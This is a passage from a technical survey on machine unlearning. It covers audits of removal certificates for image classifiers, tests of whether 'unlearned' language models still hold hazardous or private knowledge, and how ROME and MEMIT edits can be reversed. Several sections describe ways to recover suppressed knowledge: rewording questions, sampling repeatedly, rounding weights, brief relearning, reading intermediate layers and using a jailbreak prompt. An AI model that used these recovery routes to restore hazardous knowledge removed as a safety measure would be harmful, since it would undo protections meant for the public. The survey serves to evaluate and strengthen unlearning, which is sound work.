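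Simple accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Because the researchers chose the forget set at random, a retrained model should be about equally accurate on the forgotten photographs and the test photographs. After the Hessian-based update, the network classified 67% of the forgotten photographs correctly and 51% of the test photographs. After fine-tuning, the figures were 59% and 53%.

The Hessian-based update is a Newton step with added noise, and it has a published certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute its failure here to the fact that the proof requires a convex loss, and this network's loss isn't convex. This is the audit's most useful result, because a developer who overlooked that condition couldn't have learned of the failure from the certificate alone.

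The bounds in the table apply only to claims with δ = 0, whereas certificates that rely on Gaussian noise have a small positive δ. The researchers derived a version for positive δ, but it is uninformative when the pool has thousands of batches. The guesses still refute an ordinary certificate. The reference model contains no information about the auditor's choice, so if the certificate held, the chance of guessing this well from an updated model would be at most e^ε times the chance of doing so by luck, plus δ. For a bound of about 80, the chance by luck is roughly e^(−160). Even if ε were 50 and δ were 0.00001, the auditor would guess this well in at most about one run in 100,000.

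The signal for gradient ascent nearly disappeared on Shakespeare, and differences in settings are a simpler explanation than the method suiting text better than images. On CIFAR-100, the researchers ran two epochs of ascent with a learning rate of 0.001, followed by 48 epochs of fine-tuning at rates of up to 0.1. The bound was almost the same as for fine-tuning alone, so the ascent probably changed little. On Shakespeare, the ascent had a learning rate 50 times higher and took up two of the eight epochs. Settings also mattered for the alternating method. Lengthening the alternating phase from four epochs to seven lowered the bound for its strongest form on Shakespeare from 9.97 to 0.17.

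The bounds for the two datasets aren't on the same scale. With 100 guesses per run, even perfect guessing on Shakespeare would give a bound of only about 34. The bound of 16.06 for fine-tuning on Shakespeare corresponds to about 88% correct guesses, while the larger bound of 81.5 on CIFAR-100 corresponds to 66%.

The choice of forget set also changed the results. When the forgotten and retained photographs came from mostly separate classes, the bound fell from 142.5 to 10 for the Hessian-based update, and from about 100 to 0 for the alternating method with its most frequent ascent steps. The researchers suggest that randomly chosen forgotten photographs share features with the retained ones, so traces of them survive. Fine-tuning and gradient ascent did slightly worse with separate classes, so neither kind of forget set is always the harder test.

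### What a low bound can hide

Although a high bound refutes a removal claim, removal may still have failed when the bound is low. The clipping method scored about zero both when its certificate was for ε = 1 and when it was for ε = 100,000. The second is effectively no guarantee, so the strength of the guarantee can't explain the low score.

One possible reason is that the clipping method faced a less sensitive test. Its noise hides the effect of single photographs, so the researchers used six batches of 750 and asked the auditor to identify exactly which batches had been selected. With only 20 possible selections, even perfect guessing in all 100 test runs could prove only a single-digit ε. Testing in batches can also hide a known failure. When the researchers tested gradient ascent with batches of 500, its bound never exceeded 1.29, but it reached about 90 with single photographs. The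 zero for clipping and the 80 for fine-tuning therefore don't measure the difference between the two methods.

A low score can also come from a model that has lost most of what it knew. The researchers varied the noise in the Hessian-based update:

| Noise on each weight | Lower bound on ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

Rewind-to-Delete, the certified method that returns to earlier weights, also had low bounds. But its guarantee requires a form of training that reached only about 4% accuracy on this task, so the network had learned little that could be removed.

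The low score for clipping is probably genuine, because noise replaces most of the original network even at ε = 100,000. In that run, each noisy step shrank the weight vector to a length of at most 0.225, then noise of 0.001 on each of roughly 270,000 weights added a vector about 0.5 long. The certified ε is huge because the proof is loose.

To test whether gaps between certificates and audits come from loose proofs or weak tests, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited simple convex models, whose weights they could read directly. For a linear regression with noise added to its weights and a certificate of ε = 1, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 0.39. For a model with a single weight, updated with the certified Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, the lower bound was only 2.3 against a certificate of ε = 100. The step's actual error was about a fifth of the proven limit, so the developer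 would have added about five times as much noise as necessary. For logistic regression, the actual error was 0.003% of the limit and the audit detected nothing. A large gap between a certificate and an audit can therefore mean that the removal was much better than the certificate guaranteed.

The shape of the scores can also weaken a test. Hayes and colleagues warn that an unlearning method might leave a record's scores in two separate clusters. A single bell curve fits such scores badly, so U-LiRA could miss a record that a better test would identify. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' bound would still be valid, because its proof doesn't assume bell curves, but it would be lower than it should be.

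### The cost of auditing a method

The audits of uncertified methods took 60 runs for each configuration, with 50 to fit the curves and 10 to test the guesses. Each run trains a model and then unlearns part of its data, so it takes at least as much computation as ordinary training. On the researchers' hardware, a run took 45 minutes to an hour, so 60 runs amount to 45 to 60 hours. The clipping audit needed 1,100 runs because it fits separate curves for each of the 20 possible selections, using 50 runs per selection and another 100 for testing.

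An auditor with only one update to check should therefore not run this audit, because retraining once takes at most about a sixtieth of the computation and also gives the developer a clean model. The audit makes sense for a method that the developer will use many times. If unlearning takes a tenth of the computation of retraining, each audit run uses as much computation as 1.1 retrainings and each deletion saves 0.9, so it takes 74 deletions to save as much as a 60-run audit uses. If a certified method saves only 10%, the most that clipping saved on a pretrained network, each run uses as much as 1.9 retrainings, and it takes about 21,000 deletions to make up for 1,100 runs.

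Those savings apply only if later updates resemble the audited ones. Changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the kind of forget set can make a method that passed the audit fail it, as the results for the alternating method show. The auditor also needs the training data and the code for training and unlearning, and this audit assumes the auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the data. Few auditors could repeat a large language model's original training even once. Hayes and colleagues could test PaLM 2 only because they removed examples from a small fine-tuning set, and even that took 2,400 models.

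### A cheaper audit that accepts fine-tuning

In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that needs neither a retrained model nor a large collection of comparison models. The audit is based on "proof of ignorance", which means showing that a model doesn't know something. They applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets.

The results of Ye and colleagues partly agree with those of Sarmasarkar and colleagues. Methods based on the Hessian, or on a related curvature matrix called the Fisher information, failed even when they had formal certificates. Methods that deliberately worsen the model's fit to the forget set also failed, and they damaged the model. But Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove the requested data, whereas fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 left enough of it for a bound above 80.

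The difference in design probably explains much of this. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use 50 earlier runs to learn how each photograph scores when it was in the training data and when it wasn't, then add up thousands of weak clues. Their audit can therefore detect a remaining dependence too small to see in any one photograph. An audit without those runs has no baseline for each photograph, so it is likely to detect only larger traces. On CIFAR-100, the gap between accuracy on forgotten and test photographs was 16 percentage points after the Hessian-based update and 6 points after fine-tuning, so a less sensitive audit could easily detect the first and miss the second.

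The methods may differ too. "Fine-tuning" covers a range of learning rates and durations, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried one schedule on each dataset. A longer schedule or a higher learning rate might remove more.

Ye and colleagues add that retraining and fine-tuning can succeed even when the target data remain in the original dataset. If the updated models were still training on those records, then the records had not been removed by the standard of the retrained reference. An audit that passed such models would be measuring whether their outputs reveal knowledge of the records. Passing that audit could satisfy someone worried about what a model reveals, but it wouldn't show that the records no longer influence the model.

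## Does removed knowledge stay removed in language models?

Developers who want a language model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, usually have no exact forget set and so no retrained reference. They therefore ask the updated model questions about the topic. A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model still contains it but no longer outputs it, or that the update damaged the model so much that it can't answer questions about anything. To find out which, researchers reword the questions, sample many answers, round the weights, or train the model a little further.

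### How the methods change a model

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, tends to wreck the model when used alone, so developers usually add a term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss, called gradient difference, as

loss = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where L is the ordinary training loss and α sets how much the retained text counts. Since −log p has no upper limit, the first term keeps pushing even after the model has become very unlikely to produce the text.

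Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forgotten text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the NPO loss as the average over the forget set of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r)

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the value that Abitante and colleagues used, it falls to one half once the text is about 59,000 times less likely than before. For a passage of 50 tokens, that takes a drop of only about 20% in the probability of each token. NPO usually gets a retain term too,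 either ordinary training on retained text or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It pushes the activations at an intermediate layer towards random values on hazardous text and keeps them near their original values on ordinary text. Later layers then receive noise when the hazardous topic comes up, though their weights may still hold relevant information.

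All three methods reward changed outputs or activations on chosen texts, which suppression alone can achieve.

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including biology and cybersecurity, that models learned in pretraining. TOFU uses material about invented authors, and MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers first fine-tune a model on the material and then try to remove what it learned from the forget set, so they can also build a retrained reference by fine-tuning without that set.

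### Reworded questions and repeated answers

Rewording a question is sometimes enough to recover removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger report that in 2024 Lynch and colleagues recovered information from a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter, using methods as simple as changing the format of the questions. RMU, an unlearning method, resisted many automated attacks but failed against prompts that people wrote by hand. An auditor who fails to recover knowledge with a hundred wordings therefore has little evidence that another wording would also fail.

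Asking the same question many times is a more systematic test. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, while deployed systems often sample tokens according to their probabilities. If a forgotten answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, greedy decoding may never produce it, but the chance that it appears at least once in 128 samples is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%.

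*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. The researchers drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from versions of a language model with about a billion weights, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives the resulting leakage with unrestricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is the researchers' own method, here combined with gradient difference.

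| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Rising leakage, which the researchers present as a sign that unlearning failed, is evidence of remaining knowledge only when it exceeds the retrained reference's leakage. The reference never saw the answers, yet it "leaks" on 62% of the questions after 128 tries, so it must be guessing them. For example, one MUSE question asks which bus route will replace route 666. The correct answer is 669, and the retrained model gave it in at least one of 64 samples, perhaps because the question suggests a similar number. Compared with the reference, NPO still fails, by 12 percentage points at 128 samples, and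 BLUR-NPO passes.

RULE repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning, finds the answers that leak, and adds them to the forget set. This nearly stopped the leakage on TOFU without lowering the score on retained questions. The improvement was smaller on MUSE news. After 16 samples, leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.50 with RULE and 0.77 with ordinary NPO. A model that leaks on 4% of questions when the retrained reference leaks on 62% may satisfy someone who wants to prevent disclosure. But it doesn't match the reference, because it avoids answers that an uninformed model would sometimes guess.

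Sampling settings also affect measured leakage. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with more samples when the researchers let the model choose only from the most likely tokens, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. An auditor who tests only the current product's settings could miss leakage that appears when those settings change.

On WMDP, RMU leaked more as the researchers drew more samples with few restrictions. NPO stayed at 26% under every setting, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This wasn't successful removal, because the NPO model chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" more than 90% of the time when the researchers added that option, and produced gibberish when they asked for written answers.

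### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory, a process called quantisation. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a simple version, which rounds each weight w in a block to a multiple of a step size:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.0520 to 0.0505. With 4 bits the step is 0.01, and both values round to 0.05, so the rounding undoes the change. With 8 bits the step is 0.000625, and the two values round to different multiples.

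The researchers tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without retain terms, on the MUSE news articles and books. With a retain term, the updated models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. In one test on the books, it rose from 13% to about 89%. The researchers attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to protect the model's other abilities, while pretraining of one comparable model peaked at 0.0003.

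Rounding a model's weights adds no information about the forget set, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights all along. A large recovery is therefore unusually strong evidence that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. A developer could also accidentally restore the knowledge by releasing a compressed version of an "unlearned" model.

Newer results suggest that how much removed knowledge returns after rounding depends heavily on the unlearning method and its settings. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested 150 models unlearned on TOFU with eight methods. They scored stability under 4-bit rounding so that 1 means no change. They penalised falls as well as rises, because rounding can lower a result simply by making the model write worse. For a common measure of word overlap with the correct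 answer, the average stability score was 0.93. A rise from 21% to 83% would have scored 0.40. They included only models that kept at least 80% of the original's general ability and counted as unlearned before rounding.

Comparison with a model retrained without the removed data helps distinguish recovered knowledge from other effects of rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports four MUSE forgetting scores before and after 4-bit rounding. The retrained model's scores changed by 0.2 to 5.9 points out of 100. The score for the paper's own method, MASC, on questions about the news articles rose 9.4 points, from 19.4 to 28.8. The rounded retrained model scored 35.4 on the same questions, so MASC's increase does not by itself show that removed knowledge returned.

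Several groups have made unlearning survive rounding. Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, at a learning rate of about 0.0001 or higher. They then merge the adapters into the weights, which produces changes large enough to cross the rounding steps. On the MUSE books, this moved one method's membership score after rounding from −25.7 to −5.9, where 0 would match a retrained model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead chooses weights for which nearby settings also preserve the unlearning, so that small rounding errors matter less. With *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, the removed knowledge did not consistently return at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit rounding reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

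An update can survive this test because it was large or stable enough, without having removed the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to process 100 removal requests on Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to zero. It stayed at zero after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and was at most 0.03% with paraphrased inputs, a jailbreak prompt, or five examples of the forgotten text in the prompt. Brief further training then raised it to 78.2%.

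### The logic of a relearning test

A relearning test trains the updated model briefly and checks whether the missing knowledge comes back. If the update only suppressed the knowledge, a little training may be enough to restore it. But a model that never saw the facts can also learn them from this training, and a capable model may learn them quickly. Suppose that 50 steps of training raise an updated model's score from 25% to 60%. If the same steps raise a never-trained model's score from 25% to 55%, only five points of the updated model's gain suggest that knowledge survived.

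*BLADE* (2026) tests a method of the same name, which scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability on the smallest TOFU forget set. Its results worsened after a single pass of training on the forget set. Since that pass re-teaches the answers being tested, the decline means little unless it is compared with the result for a model retrained without that set.

Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid re-teaching. They use facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Under their strict definition, an update has removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In terms of information theory, the mutual information between the updated weights and the answer is zero.

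One test of whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights uses a set of unrelated facts, such as the dates of different events. The developer unlearns all of them, then the tester retrains the model on some and checks whether it also recovers the others. Learning the date of one event shouldn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so any other facts the model recovers were probably still in its weights.

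They applied this to Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from separate subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, using only updates that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. In every case the updated model regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining recovered the dates that RMU had suppressed even when the researchers made the unlearning so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

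The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options would score 25% on average. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would be a score of about 53%. After subtracting the 25% for guessing from both scores, about 79% of the original model's knowledge would remain, which is still far from removal.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a model on random birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after retraining on the others, so the retraining taught it little about the ones being tested. No such control exists for facts learned in pretraining, since it would require a Llama model that had never read them. Some of the recovery of those facts could come from overlap between questions that the filtering missed.

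Two of the methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, did much better on the birthdays. Their recovery rates were below 35%, roughly what a model never trained on them would score if the original answered nearly every question correctly. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are stored more superficially and are easier to remove, though they tried only one such dataset. TOFU and MUSE also add their material by fine-tuning, so good results on them may not carry over to hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

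The researchers checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that certainly contained some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. The test also recovered the knowledge from a model that its developers had deliberately made hard to fine-tune, once the researchers had tried enough learning rates and training lengths.

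A failed recovery is less informative than a successful one. If an update hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. The test is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

### Relearning from unrelated text

Xu and colleagues varied what the relearning text contained. They chose arXiv abstracts and code as the material to forget, and started from the Yi-6B model whose accuracy had fallen to zero. The table gives its accuracy on the forgotten text after further training. The first column is the amount of new text relative to the size of the forget set.

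| Amount of text | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The recoveries in the last column don't prove that the forgotten passages survived, even though unrelated text can't re-teach them. Gradient ascent had damaged the model's ability to handle text in general, and the new training repaired it. Any competent language model can probably predict much of an abstract or a computer program without having seen it before. The researchers compare each recovery with the original model, but a comparison with a model never trained on those passages would be more informative.

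Milder updates avoid part of this problem. With RMU at a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 48.9% on the forgotten text and from 65.5% to 58.6% on the retained text. Relearning then raised accuracy to 79.8% on the forgotten text and 64.6% on the retained text.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone various attempts to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the attack restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after removal with RMU and 30 after removal with an adaptive version of RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little accuracy, so they looked resistant to the attack.

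### Comparing recovery with a retrained model

Where a retrained reference exists, the comparison is straightforward. Lee and colleagues trained each unlearned TOFU model for one pass on the forget set, did the same with the retrained reference, and compared the gains. If the unlearned model gains a and the retrained one gains b, their score is

1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

Gains of 30 and 20 points would score 0.8. The word-overlap measure, which had been very stable under rounding, averaged only 0.20. So models that passed as unlearned on that measure responded to relearning very differently from a model that had never seen the answers.

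The same researchers also propose a test that needs no further training. They run the original model on a question, replace its activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model, and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. If the original model can still produce the answer, the unlearned model's activations still contain it. They then do the same with the retrained model's activations to see how large the drop should be. If the retrained model's activations lower the log-probability of the answer by 2.0 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, that layer counts as 25% erased. As a check, they scored models trained without a tenth, half, or all of the forget set. The models with a billion weights scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1, respectively.

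In image classification, comparison with a control model retrained without the forgotten class has changed the verdict on some unlearning methods. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to restore a forgotten class without using any real images. They generated artificial activations near the boundaries between the remaining classes, labelled them as the forgotten class, and retrained only the final layer. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of them allowed more than the control did. The control can show some recovery because features learned from other images can help a model recognise a class it has never seen.

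In the survey *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues ran recovery attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a limit on how much the attacks could change the weights. Models updated by gradient ascent or influence functions recovered very differently from a retrained model, while fine-tuned models behaved much like it. Comparing against only one retrained model may not be enough, because the order of the training data can affect how a model behaves.

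### What more durable removal costs

Some methods resist relearning better than the standard ones. Xu and colleagues combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten material. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. However, the unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retained text from 65.5% to 51.4%. They tested relearning for this method only with retained or unrelated text, although in their main experiments training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

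*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on hazardous knowledge and dates. Its unlearning method, MCU, targets minor components of the model's internal representations, which are directions in which activations vary relatively little. The researchers compared models that had nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten facts before the attack and similar loss on ordinary text. Adding MCU consistently lowered the accuracy that the attack recovered. Matching starting accuracy matters because a model that begins at 40% has less room to recover than one that begins at 25%.

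A developer can also distil the unlearned model, which means training a second network to reproduce its outputs. If the second network starts from random weights, it can't inherit knowledge that never appears in the first one's outputs. This requires another large training run. A network trained to match the full output probabilities may also copy traces of the forgotten answers. The NPO model in the TOFU experiment, for instance, still gave the correct answer in about a fifth of single samples.

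Filtering hazardous documents out of the data before pretraining avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, as long as the filter finds them all. For an existing model, this means pretraining again, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical. For a new model, the developer only has to screen the data and accept the loss of any useful text the filter wrongly removes. Filtering can't stop someone from teaching the model the missing facts later or supplying them in a prompt. But auditors could use a model trained on filtered data, even a small one, to measure how fast hazardous facts can be learned from scratch. Tests on hazardous knowledge currently lack such a control.

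## Do closed-form edits delete a fact or overwrite it?

Developers also use closed-form edits to remove single facts. Since a formula produces the weight change, anyone with the right inputs can check the arithmetic, which isn't possible with gradient ascent or fine-tuning. How useful that check is depends on what the formula covers.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the token's activations into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the activations. W works somewhat like a lookup table. For example, the key for "Eiffel Tower" returns a value from which later layers can extract the tower's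 location, Paris. But all the entries share the same weights, so changing one can disturb others.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject of 1,000 factual statements, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones recovered the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, which is a large share for one activation but less than half.

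### The ROME update

The same paper introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one fact in one layer. The developer first computes the subject's key, averaging over short random texts placed before the name. Gradient descent then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer when v replaces the layer's usual output. Only the last step has a closed form:

new W = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

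The first factor, v − Wk, is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the layer currently returns. The rest of the added term equals 1 when multiplied by k, so the new matrix maps k exactly to v.

C is the sum of kkᵀ over many other keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Of all the changes to W that would send k to v, this one alters the layer's outputs for the sampled keys the least, measured by the sum of squared changes. C⁻¹ keeps the change small in directions that other keys use heavily.

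### Two routes to one fact

Suppose a layer has weights W = [1, 1], and an output of 1 means the layer returns a certain fact. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), which might come from two names for the same landmark, both give 1, so either key retrieves the fact. With each key counted once, C is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula.

The developer edits the weights so that the first key returns 0. The gap is −1, so the change is [−1, 0] and the new weights are [0, 1]. The first key now returns exactly 0, but the second still returns 1. If the goal was to remove the fact, rather than only stop the first key from retrieving it, the weights should be [0, 0].

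The edit may still work on an ordinary rewording of the question. If the rewording's key is (0.9, 0.1), the output falls from 1 to 0.1, because most of that key lies along the edited one. Testing such rewordings wouldn't reveal the second route.

The change [−1, 0] also lies along the edited key, so someone with the weights from before and after the edit can subtract them and see which key the developer edited.

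### Many facts and several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, puts the edited keys side by side in a matrix K and the gaps in a matrix R, then computes

change in W = R · Kᵀ · (C + K · Kᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits six layers in order. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap between the current activation and the target, the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. The developer recomputes the activations after each edit, because it changes the inputs to the layers above.

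*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, while MEMIT only minimises a squared error. In the two-key layer, with C still the identity, MEMIT would move the first output from 1 to 0.5, halfway to the new value. In practice, the developer chooses how much weight to give the old keys.

By its equation, MEMIT overwrites a fact rather than deleting it. It minimises the error on everything the layer already stores plus the error on the new facts. The old fact stays in the first sum, and the new one outweighs it. Deleting the old fact would mean dropping its term, as the Newton updates in certified unlearning do with a forgotten record.

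### Recovering the original answer

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much of a fact survives an edit. The researchers edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using 587 facts from CounterFact (a collection of statements for testing edits) and 454 from the question-answering set zsRE. Each fact had a one-token answer that GPT-J gave correctly before the edit. An attack counted as successful if the original answer was among 20 candidates. They reasoned that a person whose phone number appears in a list of even 10 candidates has little privacy.

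Some attacks read candidate answers from the model's intermediate layers, and another reworded the question and sampled answers. The table gives the success rates, using the better of two attacks on the intermediate layers. The edits aimed for a meaningless reply ("dummy"), a specific false answer, or maximum uncertainty at every layer the researchers chose to protect.

| Edit | CounterFact, inner layers | CounterFact, rewording | zsRE, inner layers | zsRE, rewording |
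|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, meaningless reply | 38% | 29% | 59% | 13% |
| ROME, false answer | over 99% | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| ROME, maximum uncertainty | 2% | 28% | 3% | 19% |
| MEMIT, meaningless reply | 73% | 49% | 89% | 29% |
| MEMIT, false answer | 99% | 36% | 90% | 33% |
| MEMIT, maximum uncertainty | 39% | 51% | 40% | 30% |

The paper's headline figure is the 38% in the first row. The second row matters more here because ROME was built to replace one answer with another, and on CounterFact the true answer could almost always still be recovered after the edit. Editing the model toward uncertainty nearly stopped attacks that read the inner layers of ROME-edited models, but did nothing against attacks that reworded the prompt on CounterFact. Adding reworded prompts to the edit didn't help either, unless the attacker happened to use the same ones.

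These rates probably overstate how much knowledge remained. Patil and colleagues didn't run the attacks on a model that had never learned the facts, and 20 guesses at a country or a language will often include the right one, though guessing is a less likely explanation for rates near 100%. The models are also old, so the figures are best read as the first demonstration of a problem.

Newer work suggests why the original answer survives. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, to make 3,000 edited facts revert. When they applied the mask to edits it hadn't been trained on, the original answer became more likely than the replacement for 68% to 82% of them, across ROME and MEMIT and three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched the original model's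 for 60% to 78% of these edits. The mask zeroed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer.

The mask can't have contained the answers to facts that weren't in its training data, although it may encode which answers are common for a given type of question. Setting a weight to zero also doesn't restore its old value. Much of the original knowledge must therefore have been elsewhere in the model or in the weights that the mask kept. Holmov and colleagues traced the edits' effect to attention. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so much that it drowns out the original fact, which the feed-forward layers still process much as before. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits lowered their success rate from 98% to 38%.

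An attacker may not need the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) used only the edited weights to infer the answer an edit had inserted, and also restored the model's original outputs with high accuracy.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found some evidence on the other side. When ordinary fine-tuning wiped out an edit, the model didn't always return to its original answer. In one example, the edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model said "London". So if further training, as in a relearning test, fails to recover the old answer, that is weak evidence that the edit deleted it.

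### Paraphrases and implied facts

On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For GPT-J the figure was 99.1%. These are good results for an editing method, but the score only compares two probabilities. A model that gives the new answer 60% of the time and the old one 30% of the time would pass, and anyone who asked it a few times would probably get both answers.

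An edit carries over less easily to a reversed statement than to a reworded one. Meng and colleagues note that ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. The model retrieves the fact through the key for the Space Needle in the first sentence and through the key for Seattle in the second. As in the example, these are two routes to the fact, and if a developer edits only the first, the model can still retrieve the fact through the second.

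Facts that follow from the edited one raise the same difficulty. If an edit changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, related answers should change too, such as the city where the French president works. Holmov and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which edits failed to carry over to related facts, and they argue that suppression explains the failure. An edit that suppresses an answer at one point in the network need not affect a question that reaches the old knowledge by another path.

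Overwriting can also create new falsehoods. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. A person who asks a company to remove her address is poorly served if the model then confidently gives someone else's. For this reason, Patil and colleagues rule out false answers as a practical way to protect sensitive information.

### The weight change reveals the edited subject

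In the two-key layer, subtracting the old weights from the new ones exposed the edited key. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, proved that this also works for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later variant, and tested it on three models with six to eight billion weights. The rank of the difference between the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in it, usually equals the number of edited facts. After a correction for the key statistics, those directions span the same space as the edited keys, so an observer can check how closely any candidate subject's key fits that space.

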